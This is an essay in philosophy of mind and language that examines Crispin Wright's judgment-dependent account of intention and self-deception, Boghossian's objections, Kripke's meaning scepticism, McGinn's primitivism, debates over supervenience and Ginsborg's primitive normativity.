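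This equation implies nothing about cases in which the C-conditions do not hold. It leaves open whether the driver who changes gear without thinking about it intends to do so, just as the equation for red leaves open the colour of the chameleon in the dark. We may know what she would have judged if a passenger had asked her, but the equation does not imply that she already intended to change gear.

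Two of Wright's four requirements look easy to meet. Anyone who has the concept of intention can see, without research, that attentive and clear-headed people intend what they think they intend. Jones can have the concepts of intending and shopping whether or not he intends to go shopping, so requiring him to have them does not presuppose the fact that his judgment has to settle. The difficulty comes from the clause about self-deception.

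### Presuming that Jones is not deceiving himself

People can be wrong about their own intentions, and Hossein Khani's *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception* quotes some of Wright's examples. One man cannot become conscious of the real intention behind what he is doing. Another convinces himself that he has formed an admirable but difficult intention, such as giving up smoking, when he has not. The cause may also be physical, such as a drug. The equation would be false of such people if the C-conditions included them, so Wright begins by excluding self-deception.

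But this makes the equation as empty as the one about people who get shapes right. Wright uses "self-deception" for any motivated condition that might leave someone ignorant of his intentions or mistaken about them, and nobody could list all of these conditions. Requiring that Jones be free of them comes close to requiring that nothing stops him from being right. Normal eyesight is different, because an optician can test it without knowing the colour of any tomato. It is hard to imagine testing whether Jones is deceiving himself about shopping without first finding out whether he really intends to go.

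Wright answers that we can believe Jones without first establishing that he is free of self-deception. We are entitled to presume that he is unless we have definite evidence against it, and Wright regards this presumption as part of how talk about intention works. He therefore deletes the clause about self-deception. The remaining conditions, grasp of the concepts and attentiveness, are substantial.

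After the deletion, the equation is not true of everybody, because some people deceive themselves, so nobody can know a priori that it is. Wright settles for a weaker claim, which *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* explains by distinguishing the general equation from its instances, each of which concerns one person on one occasion. If we know of nothing that suggests Jones is self-deceived this morning, it is reasonable to believe that the equation holds for Jones this morning. This belief is reasonable a priori, because we did not have to study Jones or anybody else first.

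Wright then asks why this should be so. If Jones's intentions were distinct from his opinions about them, we ought to suspend judgment until we had some evidence that the two agree. Wright's explanation is that Jones's opinions determine his intentions *defeasibly*, meaning that they settle what he intends unless evidence of self-deception overturns them. As long as Jones's view of himself is coherent and fits what he does, nothing beyond his opinion makes it true that he intends to go shopping.

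We often trust people by default, even on subjects where their opinion does not settle the truth. We believe a stranger who tells us the time, though his thinking that it is noon does not make it noon. Wright considered this comparison in 2000 and replied that we can lose our trust in a person's word on most subjects, but not on what he hopes, believes, fears and intends. If we learn that Jones has poor colour vision or a bad memory, we may stop believing anything he says about colours or the past. But we could not find that he was sincere, understood his words and yet was hopelessly unreliable about his own attitudes, because we would no longer be thinking of him as someone who had intentions at all.

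This is a good reason to think that our trust in avowals is unusual. It is a weaker reason to think that Jones's judgment makes any particular avowal true, since it implies only that his opinions about his intentions cannot all be wrong.

### The man who cannot play chess

Evidence against an avowal often turns up later. Doron said that he wanted to play chess, but his play may show that he does not understand the rules, and Boghossian holds that this would defeat the avowal. Wright's account allows for this in different ways, depending on what has gone wrong.

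Suppose that Doron thinks chess is the game in which flat round pieces jump over one another. He does not grasp the concept of chess, so his judgment is not a best judgment and cannot settle whether he wants to play it, although he may well want a game of draughts. Or suppose that he knows the rules but finds a new excuse every time someone fetches the board. His friends then have some evidence that he is deceiving himself, and if the excuses are weak enough, they may stop presuming that he isn't. But if he puts the pieces away because he has lost interest, his avowal stands, since he wanted to play when he said so and stopped wanting to later.

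Wright thinks later behaviour can show that we were wrong about an intention, just as it can about a disposition. If a supposedly fragile vase bounces off a stone floor, we conclude that it was not fragile. Similarly, if nothing Doron does ever fits his claim to want a game, we eventually conclude that he did not want one, but until then we believe him. Wright would use this to reconcile our readiness to believe Doron with our readiness to overrule him, a combination Boghossian found puzzling.

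A harder question is whether the later behaviour only reveals what he wanted or helps to settle it. Wright has debated this with the philosopher John McDowell, who gives the example of an intention to type a full stop. McDowell says that only typing a full stop will carry it out, and that this doesn't depend on anything the person judges afterwards, since he might even forget what a full stop is. Wright agrees that only a full stop will do. But he thinks no fact quite independent of what the person later says about the intention could give it exactly that content. In his view, the content of a person's intentions depends on the best interpretation of everything he says and does, including what he has yet to say and do.

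If Wright is right, the landowner's remark that he meant ramblers too both reports his intention and helps make it true that he meant them when he formed it, before he had given ramblers any thought. This would explain how an intention can cover a case that its owner has not considered, but it is hard to accept. What a man says in June does not usually affect what was true of him the previous winter. Wright would answer that the remark does not change an earlier fact, because no fact about the intention's content was ever wholly independent of such remarks.

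The example of the chess player does little to help him here. Doron's blunders are evidence that he did not know the rules an hour earlier either, and not knowing them is enough to defeat his avowal. McDowell could accept all of this without supposing that the later game helped determine what Doron wished earlier.

### Authority without inner observation

Wright wants judgment-dependence to explain how Jones can speak about his intentions with authority and without evidence, and why it would be odd for him to say that he has no idea whether he intends to go shopping. Jones can still be wrong about his intentions. Wright contrasts this with having a headache, which a man cannot be wrong about if he understands what he is saying and means it.

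Some self-knowledge does rest on evidence. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine learns that her friend Harriet is in love with Mr Knightley, notices how much this upsets her, and concludes that he must marry no one but herself. Someone could reasonably ask Emma for her grounds, and she might have been wrong. But Wright points out that she could not have learned about all her attitudes this way. She reasoned from her dismay at the thought that Mr Knightley might return Harriet's love, and she did not have to infer that she was dismayed or what dismayed her.

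Wright finds the obvious explanation of how she knew, that she alone can see into her own mind, neat but hopeless. On that explanation, she is like someone looking into a kaleidoscope while nobody else can. This person does not need to give reasons for his reports, would not normally have to say that he didn't know what pattern was there, and is the best authority anyone else has. One of Wright's objections concerns the content of thoughts. You can look at every detail of a portrait without knowing who the sitter is. If Jones's thought of his brother were a picture before his mind, he could likewise see all of it and still have to ask who it showed, but in fact he knows perfectly well whom he is thinking about.

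Another proposal treats an avowal as an expression of a state of mind, not a report of it. "I'm in pain" would be a learned replacement for a groan, and nobody asks for the evidence behind a groan. Wright tests this with the case of a secret agent who shows no pain under torture, while his interrogators detect it with instruments. If the agent's only special advantage were that he could groan, the interrogators would know more about his pain than he does, which is absurd. People also have silent thoughts about their own states of mind, and these have the same authority without expressing anything.

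If intention is judgment-dependent, Jones settles what he intends by judging under the right conditions, so he does not need any means of finding it out. Similarly, the landowner only needs to be able to judge, when a case comes up, whether he meant it, so he does not need an inner list of all possible trespassers.

Wright finds a more modest view in the later Wittgenstein and calls it the Default View. On this view, it is simply a rule of our talk about minds that a person's word stands unless we can make better sense of him by overriding it, and there is nothing deeper to explain. Wright worries that unless something shows why the rule needs no explanation, the Default View is just an invitation to stop asking for one. But he thinks the Euthyphro contrast might supply the reason. If truth and best opinion agree too closely in this area for their agreement to count as successful detection,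 then people don't detect their intentions, and we can see why the question of how they do so has no answer.

### When other people know better

A man who is deceiving himself will have trouble noticing it. Wright therefore requires that he be at least a potential object of interpretation, so that other people could check what he says about himself against what he does. This requirement brings other people into an account of how a man's own judgments settle his intentions, and critics have asked whether his judgments still play a large enough role.

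In 2007 Alexander Miller argued that it does not, as Hossein Khani reports. On Wright's revised account, it is reasonable to accept Jones's avowal if it belongs to a coherent picture of himself that makes sense to others. Miller says the coherence of that picture explains why the shortened equation is credible, so we need not suppose that Jones's judgments determine anything. Wright's fourth requirement is meant to exclude such rival explanations. Miller also thinks the revised account may violate the independence requirement, because what Jones intends now depends partly on how others can interpret him, which his judgments do not determine.

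Wright can reply that he never claimed Jones's judgments alone determine what Jones intends. We still start from what Jones thinks he intends, even if other facts can defeat that default. But the more often other facts determine what he intends, the less his judgments explain.

Hossein Khani thinks Wright's account may survive Miller's main objection, but that the appeal to interpreters would turn it into a different theory, on which somebody else's judgments settle what Jones intends. It would then no longer explain how Jones knows his intentions directly. Hossein Khani imagines a woman alone in an abandoned city who has deceived herself into thinking she intends to go to the cinema. She could imagine an interpreter watching her, but she would have to supply the interpreter's opinions, and they would be no more reliable than her own. If we require a real interpreter, her avowals have to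 wait for someone to confirm them, and so do ours every time we form an intention.

Hossein Khani drops the worry about self-deception. If a woman deceived herself about nearly everything, she would not be a rational subject who grasped the relevant concepts, so Wright's other conditions would already exclude her. If she deceives herself only about the cinema, he regards this as a local failure that the theory was not meant to cover.

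This seems too quick. A perfectly rational man who knows what smoking is can deceive himself about whether he intends to give it up, and the shortened equation is false of him. Such cases are common. We can call them exceptions, but then we need a way to identify them, which the presumption against self-deception gave us. Leaving such cases out would also be awkward because people tend to argue about what someone intended when they already have some reason to doubt his word.

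Akeel Bilgrami and Annalisa Coliva leave the smoker more authority about what he intends. They distinguish an intention as a *commitment*, which a person makes and must answer for, from how he is disposed to behave. A person can fail to live up to a commitment and still have it. On this view the smoker may be right that he intends to give up, and his self-deception consists in a conflict between that commitment and a settled tendency to keep smoking. The distinction suits people who mean what they say and fail to do it, but it seems less suited to Wright's man who has only persuaded himself that he made a resolution, since he may have no commitment to live up to. Hossein Khani adds that Coliva would still need a way to recognize the conflict, and expects this to depend on other people's judgments.

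### Whether we detect our intentions after all

Johnston's objection to judgment-dependent colour also applies to intention. The lecture notes in *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* give the example of a man who correctly believes that he intends to come to McGill University tomorrow. He can explain his belief:

"I believe that I intend to come because I do intend to come."

If intending to come were equivalent a priori to believing, under good conditions, that one intends to come, Johnston's principle of substitution would let him say instead:

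"I believe that I intend to come because I am attentive, am not deceiving myself and believe that I intend to come."

This explains nothing, because the belief appears in its own explanation. Johnston concludes that the two phrases were never equivalent a priori.

Wright's defenders have better replies here than they had for colour. Johnston's principle applies to statements that are equivalent a priori. Once Wright has deleted the clause about self-deception, he no longer says that statements about what a person intends and what they judge they intend are equivalent in this way. He says only that it is reasonable to presume that they agree in a given case. Johnston would need a principle about presumptions, which would be harder to defend.

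They can also question the first explanation. With the tomato, light travels from its skin to John's eye, and anyone who studies vision can follow the causal story. But Wright and his critics disagree about whether the visitor's intention causes his belief about it. On Wright's view, the sentence "because I do intend to come" may only dismiss the suggestion that the visitor is confused or insincere. Ordinary usage still supports the critic. If the visitor decided a week ago and has not thought about the trip since, it is natural to think that the intention was there all week and led him to say today that he intends to come.

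Between 1992 and 1994, Jim Edwards, Richard Holton, and Miller and John Divers debated Wright's account in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Holton's paper was called *Intention Detecting*, and the view that people detect their own intentions is the alternative Wright has to exclude. Wright's arguments against inner observation and inference do not obviously exclude every version of that view. Boghossian had already asked in 1989 whether Wittgenstein had ruled out all theories on which knowing one's own mind is an achievement of some kind, and whether, if he had, judgment-dependence was the only option left.

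Analytic functionalists, whose view Miller and Divers took up in 1994, hold that our ordinary concept of a mental state is the concept of something with certain typical causes and effects. Suppose that one typical effect of an intention, in attentive people who have the concept of intention, is the belief that they have that intention. We could then know from the concept alone that Jones is probably right about what he intends. His belief would still be an effect of his intention and would not determine what he intends. If this explains the credibility of Wright's equation as well as his own proposal does, the equation fails his fourth requirement.

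The functionalist explanation also works for Doron. A state that never leads to anything like playing chess is not the wish to play chess, whatever he thinks about it. But a functionalist has to say which typical effects make the landowner's state an intention to prosecute every trespasser, rather than every trespasser except those on stilts. A functionalist who appeals to what the landowner is disposed to do faces Kripke's objections to dispositional accounts.

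Animal intentions also support detection. A dog that scratches at the door seems to intend to get out, but it presumably has no concept of intention, so it cannot judge that it has one. Wright observes that we freely credit dogs and primates with attitudes they have no concepts for. The provisional equation does not apply to the dog, so the dog is not a counterexample to it. But something other than the dog's best judgment makes it true that the dog intends to get out. In this respect the dog's intention seems much like a baby's earache, which also needs no judgment. Wright could say that human intentions differ in kind from a dog's, perhaps because we can state ours and answer for them. He would then need to show that whatever we share with the dog is not enough to make it true that Jones intends to go shopping.

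### The judgment already has a content

Boghossian's own objection, also from 1989, concerns the judgments themselves. A judgment has content just as an intention does: Jones judges *that he intends to go shopping*. Boghossian argues that this defeats any attempt to explain mental content in general by appealing to judgments. His argument runs as follows:

1. If best judgments constitute facts of some kind, then neither the C-conditions nor anything else on the judgment's side of the equation may presuppose that something else has already fixed facts of that kind.
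2. Jones's judgment can settle that he intends to go shopping only if it has the right content. A judgment that he intends to go swimming would not do, and a judgment with no content would settle nothing.
3. The content of a judgment is a fact about mental content.
4. The equation therefore presupposes at least one fact about mental content that the judgment did not constitute.
5. The same is true of any equation of this form, so best judgments cannot constitute the facts about mental content in general.

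A second judgment by Jones would not help to fix the content of the first, because something would have to fix the content of the second as well, and then of a third.

The objection resembles Wright's reason for doubting that judgment determines shape. An observer who walks round a lump of clay must rely on the clay to keep its shape, although her judgment has not yet settled what that shape is. Jones must likewise rely on his judgment to have a content, although the judgment has not settled what that content is. Fashion does not raise the same difficulty. If enough of the right people judge a hat fashionable, that may make it so, but the content of their judgment does not depend on which hats are in fashion.

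Wright could reply by limiting his claim. Perhaps something else gives Jones's judgment its content, and the judgment settles only whether he has the intention it mentions. This is not circular, because an intention is not a judgment. The lecture notes in *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* leave room for this reply. They observe that Boghossian's argument concerns belief most directly, and that there seems to be no argument for extending the result to every mental state. But it would be strange if belief worked differently from all other mental states.

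The limited claim might explain why Jones is an authority on his own intentions. But Wright also hopes to treat meaning in the same way, and the limited claim is not enough for that. Suppose a woman judges that she means plus by "plus", and by default she is right. Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes this a judgment about plus and not about quus. If Wright answers that something other than judgment fixes its content, then that thing, rather than her judgment, answers the sceptic.

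The landowner's case shows the same limit. When he judges that he intends to prosecute trespassers, his judgment may settle that he intends this and does not merely like the idea. It cannot settle whether the neighbour with the drone is a trespasser in the sense he had in mind, because that depends on the content of the judgment. A later judgment, "I meant drones as well", might settle it. But that reintroduces Wright's claim that what a person says afterwards can help determine what he intended before.

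Wright can also reply, as he did about red, that he is relating judgments to facts and not defining either. This answers a charge of circular definition, but Boghossian's objection, like Johnston's about colour, is about the order of dependence. A judgment must already have some content to be a judgment, so judgments cannot be the source of all content.

A defender could answer that neither comes first. Perhaps Jones's attitudes, his opinions about them and his actions all depend on one another, much as playing cards can hold each other up. His opinions would then help to determine what he intends without being the source of all content. This view is weaker than the one Boghossian attacks and probably more plausible, but it is no longer clear how it applies to an intention that its owner has never formed an opinion about. Hossein Khani thinks that the appeal to interpreters makes Wright more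 vulnerable to Boghossian's objection, because it leaves the content of Jones's judgments mysteriously indeterminate.

In 1989 Boghossian concluded that a judgment-dependent conception of meaning did not seem to be a stable option. By 2012 he had softened his position. He still found it hard to see how judgments could constitute facts about mental content in general, but he agreed with Wright that the difficulty "doesn't decisively refute such views". He also thought Wright's approach worth pursuing because avowals are so hard to explain by inner observation. If Wright keeps to the limited claim, he still needs to explain how the landowner's judgment comes to be about trespassers in the first place. Boghossian himself thinks that facts of this sort are real but may not reduce to anything else.

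## The horse and the cow on a dark night: McGinn, Boghossian and irreducible content

On a dark night, a man named Neil sees a cow in a field and takes it for a horse. Boghossian uses this example to show why facts about content may not reduce to facts about dispositions. Neil knows what horses are, and he means *horse* by "horse". But some cows look rather like horses, and when it is dark enough he is disposed to call those "horse" too.

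Suppose that Neil means by "horse" whatever he is disposed to call "horse". Then he means *horse or cow*, and he is right when he calls the cow "horse". The theory misidentifies what he means and counts his mistake as correct, as it does in Kripke's example of people who are disposed to get sums wrong.

In 1989 Boghossian was less impressed by Kripke's other objection, that our dispositions are finite. Neil will never meet a horse on Alpha Centauri, because he would die on the way. But physicists know how an ideal gas would behave although no gas is ideal, and we may similarly know that Neil would call those horses "horse" if he survived the trip. Boghossian admits that some idealizations are illegitimate. A tortoise isn't able to overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. Since nobody has a systematic account of which idealizations are allowed, he left it to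 Kripke to show that this one is not.

### Picking out the right dispositions

A defender of dispositions can reply that only some of them determine what Neil means. He then needs a feature that belongs to all the dispositions to use a word correctly and to no others. He also has to describe it without mentioning meaning, belief or anything else that has content, because he is trying to explain content.

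One candidate is agreement with other people, which Wright favoured in a 1980 book. On this view, Neil's disposition to call the cow a horse is a mistake if the rest of his community would not call it one. But many mistakes are systematic, so a cow that can fool Neil can fool 17,000 people just like him. If the whole community is disposed to say "horse" of such cows on dark nights, the theory implies that everyone means *horse or cow*.

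Another candidate is what Neil would say under ideal conditions. Fred Dretske proposed the conditions under which a person first learned the concept, and others have proposed those under which our minds work as they evolved to work. In such conditions, the idea goes, Neil could not make a mistake, so the things he would call "horse" then are the things he means by it. The defender needs a formula of this kind for every concept:

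O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

O stands for "conditions are ideal", S is any person and R is any concept. The formula resembles Wright's provisional equation but is much harder to make work. Wright's C-conditions for colour require that the observer understand the colour word, but a defender of dispositions is not allowed to mention understanding. Wright also never claimed that every subject matter passes his test, and he thought that shape fails it. Boghossian makes a similar point against the formula. If a property is wholly objective, its nature does not depend on anybody's abilities or judgments, so there may be no conditions in which people are bound to judge it correctly.

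### The magpie and the currawong

Some philosophers deny that any property is objective in that sense, so Boghossian gives another argument, which applies to every concept. A currawong is an Australian bird that someone could take for a magpie. Neil sees one and thinks, "There's a magpie." The light may be excellent and his eyesight perfect. He may believe that magpies look like that, or that there are no other birds in the area. He may even believe that the Pope is always right and has said this bird is a magpie.

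Philosophers call belief *holistic* because what a person comes to believe in a given situation depends on what else he believes. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything could make Neil think that he was looking at a magpie. Conditions that rule out such mistakes must therefore rule out every set of beliefs that could lead to one, and there is no end to these sets. The defender of dispositions has to rule them all out without mentioning what any belief is about. To do so, he would need to say, in terms that do not involve content, what it takes to have a belief with a particular content, which is what his theory was supposed to explain.

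In *Rule-Following II*, a survey of recent work, Reiland (2024) describes a newer theory by Jared Warren that is meant to avoid such problems. Warren counts only the dispositions that a person has in the great majority of normal situations and that survive repeated checking. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with the person's cognitive functioning. This seems to deal with the cow, since Neil could come back with a torch. It does less well with the currawong, because if Neil has the wrong idea of what magpies look like, he could keep making the mistake however often he checks, even though nothing interferes with his cognitive functioning.

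The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more general objection to Warren. Suppose a woman gives the sum in nearly all normal situations. She may mean plus and be answering correctly, or she may mean some function like quus and be answering incorrectly. Warren could rule out the second possibility by stipulating that in normal situations she does not mean any of these other functions, but he would then be using facts about meaning to explain meaning.

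Even if these objections succeed, they do not show that facts about content are irreducible. Boghossian concludes only that a successful reduction, if there is one, will not be a dispositional theory. David Lewis proposed a different kind of reduction in 1983. He held that some properties are more *natural* than others, because the things that have them are really alike, and that the best interpretation of a person takes his thoughts to be about the most natural properties that fit the evidence. Horses have much in common that they do not share with the cows that fool Neil at night. Lewis similarly thought that adding is a more eligible thing to intend than "quadding", since adding always goes on in the same way.

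Boghossian has since objected that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both the properties of physical things and functions in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Lewis's view makes it hard to see why the woman is an authority on what she means. Reiland, however, thinks that Kripke's arguments hardly weaken the view if it is a theory of thought rather than language. So the case for irreducible content rests partly on the failure of reductions so far, and someone may yet find one that works.

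### Kripke's dismissal of primitive states

If every reduction fails, Kripke's sceptic concludes that there are no facts about meaning, while a primitivist concludes that facts about meaning are of their own kind. Kripke allowed that the primitivist's suggestion might be irrefutable, but he called it "desperate" and said that the state of meaning addition by "plus" remained "completely mysterious" on this view.

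Kripke made two charges against the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state. The first is that we could not know we were in such a state. It is not supposed to be a feeling or an image that we could notice by looking inward, yet we are each fairly certain that we mean addition by "plus". The second, which Kripke thought more important, is that no such state seems possible. It would have to be a finite state of a finite mind, and he could not see how such a state could rule out every interpretation like quus.

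McGinn replied to the sceptic in *Wittgenstein on Meaning* (1984). The sceptic argues by elimination, so he has to rule out irreducible facts as well as reducible ones. Even if meaning plus is not a disposition, an image or a feeling, it may be an irreducible fact. McGinn held that the sceptic assumes without argument that talk about meaning must reduce to talk about something else, and he pointed out that Kripke had been content to do without a reduction in his own earlier work. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that McGinn ignored Kripke's short discussion of primitive states, but Boghossian's 1989 review of the book, also titled *Wittgenstein on Meaning*, credits McGinn with an effective criticism of that discussion.

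Boghossian agrees with McGinn on this point and answers both of Kripke's charges. To the first, he replies that nobody has satisfactorily explained how we know our own thoughts, so it is unfair to blame the primitivist for not doing so. Kripke would need to prove that no explanation is possible. A state may also be open to introspection without having a special feel. We know at once whether we are seeing the well-known duck-rabbit drawing as a duck or as a rabbit, although Boghossian holds that the sensory quality of the experience is the same in both cases. He also thinks the reductionist is worse off. If what Neil means were a matter of his dispositions, Neil would apparently have to infer it, which is not how people seem to know what they mean.

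As for the second charge, the discussion began from the observation that some mental states, like the landowner's intention, have general contents. Kripke finds it mysterious that a finite mind could be in such a state, but that is not an independent reason to deny that one can be. These replies show only that Kripke has not proved the state impossible, and they leave it as mysterious as before.

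Boghossian's positive reason for accepting facts about meaning is that he thinks nobody can coherently deny them. Suppose someone claims that every statement about what a sentence means is false. Then no sentence means anything. But a sentence can be false only if it means something, so if the claim were true, no statement about meaning could be false.

Kripke's sceptic avoids this difficulty by saying that statements about meaning are not attempts to state facts. When we say that Jones means addition by "plus", we may be expressing confidence that we can do business with him. Boghossian thinks this fails too. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there is no fact about its meaning, there is no fact about its truth. Yet the sceptic claims that some meaningful sentences are not candidates for truth. Boghossian argues that this claim makes sense only if truth is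 a real property, not just a device for repeating what someone has said, and that whether a thing has a real property is a matter of fact. The sceptic must therefore both assert and deny that truth is a matter of fact.

### What McGinn takes to be irreducible

McGinn and Boghossian make the same complaint about Kripke's argument but hold different views. McGinn's complaint is about "semantic discourse", talk about meaning and reference generally, including the meaning of public words. He argues that the sceptic has not excluded irreducible semantic facts, which is weaker than claiming that there are some. Summerton (1997), in *Some Remarks on McGinn and the Meaning Sceptic*, finds this objection compelling but distinguishes it from McGinn's further suggestion that Kripke overlooked some promising ways to explain meaning in other terms.

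McGinn extends the sceptic's problem to names by imagining that a speaker who says "Kripke" refers to "Kripnam", who is Kripke until a certain time and the philosopher Hilary Putnam after that. McGinn suggests that a causal account of names can exclude this, because the speaker's use of the name traces back to Kripke and not to Putnam. Summerton replies that Kripnam is Kripke until the time in question, so whatever connects the speaker's use to Kripke also connects it to Kripnam.

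McGinn also suggests that having a concept may consist in having a capacity, which he distinguishes from a disposition. This has some appeal, since a pianist who is able to play a sonata may still hit wrong notes. McGinn reads Wittgenstein as holding that to understand a word is to be able to use it, but also that meaning something is not an event, a state or a process. Boghossian finds these hard to combine, because it seems obvious that having an ability is being in a certain state. A reader's summary on McGinn's website, *Wittgenstein on Meaning, ASM Volume 1*, quotes him as saying that meaning "rests ultimately on the bedrock of our natural propensities". A thoroughgoing primitivist probably would not say this. McGinn argues that the sceptic has no right to ignore primitivism, but he does not seem to have settled on it himself.

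Boghossian's main criticism is that McGinn misunderstands what Kripke means by calling meaning normative. McGinn takes normativity to be consistency over time, so that a person uses a word correctly if she means by it now what she meant before. Boghossian objects that even the crudest dispositional theory could pass this test. If Neil has the same dispositions on Friday as he had on Monday, the theory implies that he means the same by "horse" on both days, even though it is wrong about what he means. For Boghossian, normativity concerns the relation between what Neil means by a word at a given time and how he uses it at that time. If he means *horse*, it is correct for him to apply the word to horses and incorrect to apply it to cows.

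McGinn doubts that the sceptic's argument applies to thoughts as well as words. He argues that a person can go on using the word "horse" while its meaning changes, but if the content of her concept changes, she has a different concept, so it is unclear how she could fail to use the old one consistently. Boghossian replies that if Neil thinks there is a horse in the field and the animal is a cow, we can still ask what makes his thought wrong.

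Reiland thinks that McGinn was essentially right, though for a different reason. We use words intentionally, so what a word means has to guide our use of it and make that use reasonable. Not all thinking can be intentional, because a person needs thoughts with content before she can do anything intentionally. Kripke often complains that some proposed state would not guide us in what to say in a new case. If Reiland is right, this is a fair complaint about a theory of language, but it has little force against most theories of thought.

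### Robust realism and Neil's glass of wine

Boghossian confines his own primitivism to mental content. He finds it implausible that there is a separate primitive state for meaning something by each word of a public language. Words acquire their meanings through a complicated process that involves people's beliefs, desires and intentions, and philosophers can hope to explain it. Paul Grice, for example, tried to explain what speakers mean by their words in terms of what they intend. Boghossian thinks such explanations must take the contents of the intentions for granted. In his view, at some level we can't describe content in any other terms.

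He calls his position *robust realism*. It combines three claims about judgments of meaning:

- They are factual, which Kripke's sceptic denies.
- They are irreducible, which anyone who explains meaning by dispositions denies.
- They are judgment-independent, which Wright denies.

The last claim matters for cases that nobody has considered. On Wright's view, the landowner's later remark that he meant ramblers too can help to settle what he intended. For a robust realist, the remark can only be right or wrong about a content that the intention already had. That content need not settle every case, so it may leave the case of the drone undecided. Primitivism implies that the landowner's intention had a content of its own, but it gives no method for finding out which cases that content covers.

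Boghossian regards mental causation as the greatest difficulty for robust realism, and he admits that it may be fatal. If Neil reaches for his glass because he believes there is wine in it, he does so partly because of what his belief is about. He would have left the glass alone if he had thought it held vinegar. But nerve signals make his arm muscles contract, and other physical events in his brain cause those signals. If physics is complete, meaning that physical causes are enough to explain every physical movement, it is hard to see what an irreducible content could add. A reductionist can say that the content is one of those physical causes under another name. A primitivist seems forced to say either that contents do nothing or that physics leaves out some of the causes of Neil's movements.

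Boghossian agrees with Donald Davidson that a person's reasons explain why he acted only if they caused him to act. Neil might believe that there is wine in his glass and want some, yet reach for the glass only to move it away from the edge of the table. In that case, his belief and desire don't explain why he reached for it. Boghossian therefore does not avoid the problem as some philosophers who claim to follow Wittgenstein do, by denying that beliefs and desires explain actions by causing them.

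Wright's *Critical Notice* of McGinn's book, also from 1989, concentrates on McGinn's interpretation of Wittgenstein but raises a related difficulty. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, reports Wright's point that states with content have "disposition-like" connections to behaviour. If a woman means addition by "plus", it is correct for her to say 125, but we also expect her to say it, and we expect the same of her in any number of other situations. A disposition would explain why she usually gives the sum, but not why she ought to. An irreducible state of meaning plus might explain why she ought to, but it is less clear why it would make her do it. McGinn saw the need for both, and wrote that whatever causes our use of a word should also make that use correct.

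### An exact copy of Neil

A primitivist who holds that content is irreducible can still accept that it *supervenes* on physical facts, which means that there can be no difference in content without some physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience explains the idea with a forged painting. If the forgery matches the original down to the smallest particle, it must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because nobody can change the arrangement without changing the particles.

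Content can supervene on physical facts even if we can't define it in physical terms. Similarly, two physically identical paintings would presumably be equally beautiful, although nobody can define beauty in terms of particles. The magpie argument is about definition, and shows how hard it is to state, without mentioning content, the conditions under which Neil would think of something as a magpie only if it was one. It does not imply that an exact physical copy of Neil, in an exact copy of his surroundings, could mean *currawong* by "magpie".

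The surroundings matter because content may depend on more than what is inside a person's head. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a real dollar bill with a perfect counterfeit. Both have the same shapes on them, but only one is a dollar, because of who printed it and where. Being a dollar therefore supervenes on more than the arrangement of the ink. Likewise, what Neil thinks may depend partly on which animals he has met.

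Child (2019), in *Meaning, Use, and Supervenience*, finds in Wittgenstein both the view that we can't explain meaning in other terms and an interest in how a word's meaning relates to the way people use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Child for the point that primitivists need not reject supervenience. But accepting supervenience does not solve the problem of mental causation. Even if Neil's beliefs could vary only when something physical did, the physical events in his nerves and muscles would still seem to be enough to move his arm.

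By 2015 Boghossian himself had changed his mind about supervenience, arguing that if facts about meaning are determinate, they do not supervene on facts of other kinds. His argument relies on an objection he had played down in 1989, that our dispositions are finite. Reiland reports that Boghossian now accepts that some things, such as fragile glasses, may have infinite dispositions, but denies that people have them when they respond to sums or tables, because our cognitive powers are finite. If all the other facts about a person are compatible with her meaning either of two functions, and she still means one of them, then those facts do not determine which one she means.

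Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor had gone further in 2012. They defended *semantic sovereignty*, the view that facts about meaning do not supervene on any other facts, whether physical or not. Gasparri (2021), in *Semantic Supervenience*, explains that they adapted well-known arguments about consciousness, in which philosophers imagine beings physically just like us who have no experiences. Kearns and Magidor describe pairs of possible worlds that supposedly differ only in what words or thoughts mean. They also think giving up supervenience would help with some old problems about language, including vagueness. For instance, there might be an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, even if people's use of the word "heap" doesn't fix that number.

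Gasparri defends supervenience and shows that a counterexample is harder to imagine than one might expect. Suppose that another world is just like ours except that "blue" means red there and "red" means blue. In each world, someone shows Rebecca a blue mug and asks her to write down its colour. She writes "blue" in our world and "red" in the other, so the ink marks are different, and the worlds differ in more than what their words mean. Kearns and Magidor have subtler cases, but Gasparri thinks that these fail too, even if we grant that whatever we can conceive is possible.

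Hattiangadi (2017) takes the other side, with an argument about individuals. Some philosophers believe that there are facts about which individual someone is, beyond facts about what he is like. If they are right, a world could have all the same qualities as ours but a different man in Socrates's place. People there would use the name "Socrates" just as we do, but would refer to someone else. The meaning of the name would then not supervene on the qualities of things. A defender of supervenience could add facts about who is who to the facts that fix meaning, but Hattiangadi argues that this also creates problems.

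If Kearns and Magidor are right, the landowner could have an exact physical double in a similar world who formed the same intention in the same words, but whose intention covered drones although the landowner's did not. Physical evidence could then never show which intention the landowner had. Primitivism alone does not exclude this possibility, but it is hard to believe that two people could differ in this way without differing in any other way, and most philosophers who discuss meaning take supervenience for granted.

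### Counting by twos

Ginsborg looks for a middle way between dispositions and primitive states of meaning. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by copying others, as small children learn to count by ones. The child says 42 after 40. If someone asks whether she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next. She may not be able to say what 40 plus 2 is, or to explain what this step has in common with the one before.

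Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot that has been trained on a few objects to say "green" when it sees something green. Its training and natural tendencies lead it to say "green" to new objects too, such as green apples. Ginsborg thinks the child says 42 for the same sort of reason. But the child also takes 42 to be appropriate, given the numbers she has already said. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness *primitive normativity*, because the child can recognize it without first recognizing a rule that her answer follows.

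On this account, a woman means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum and, each time she gives it, to take her answer to fit her earlier ones. Her dispositions explain why she will probably say 125. If she forgets to carry and says 115, she has failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate, so we can say she has made a mistake. Ginsborg thus reduces meaning to something more basic, but not to purely physical or behavioural facts, since she does not reduce the notion of appropriateness.

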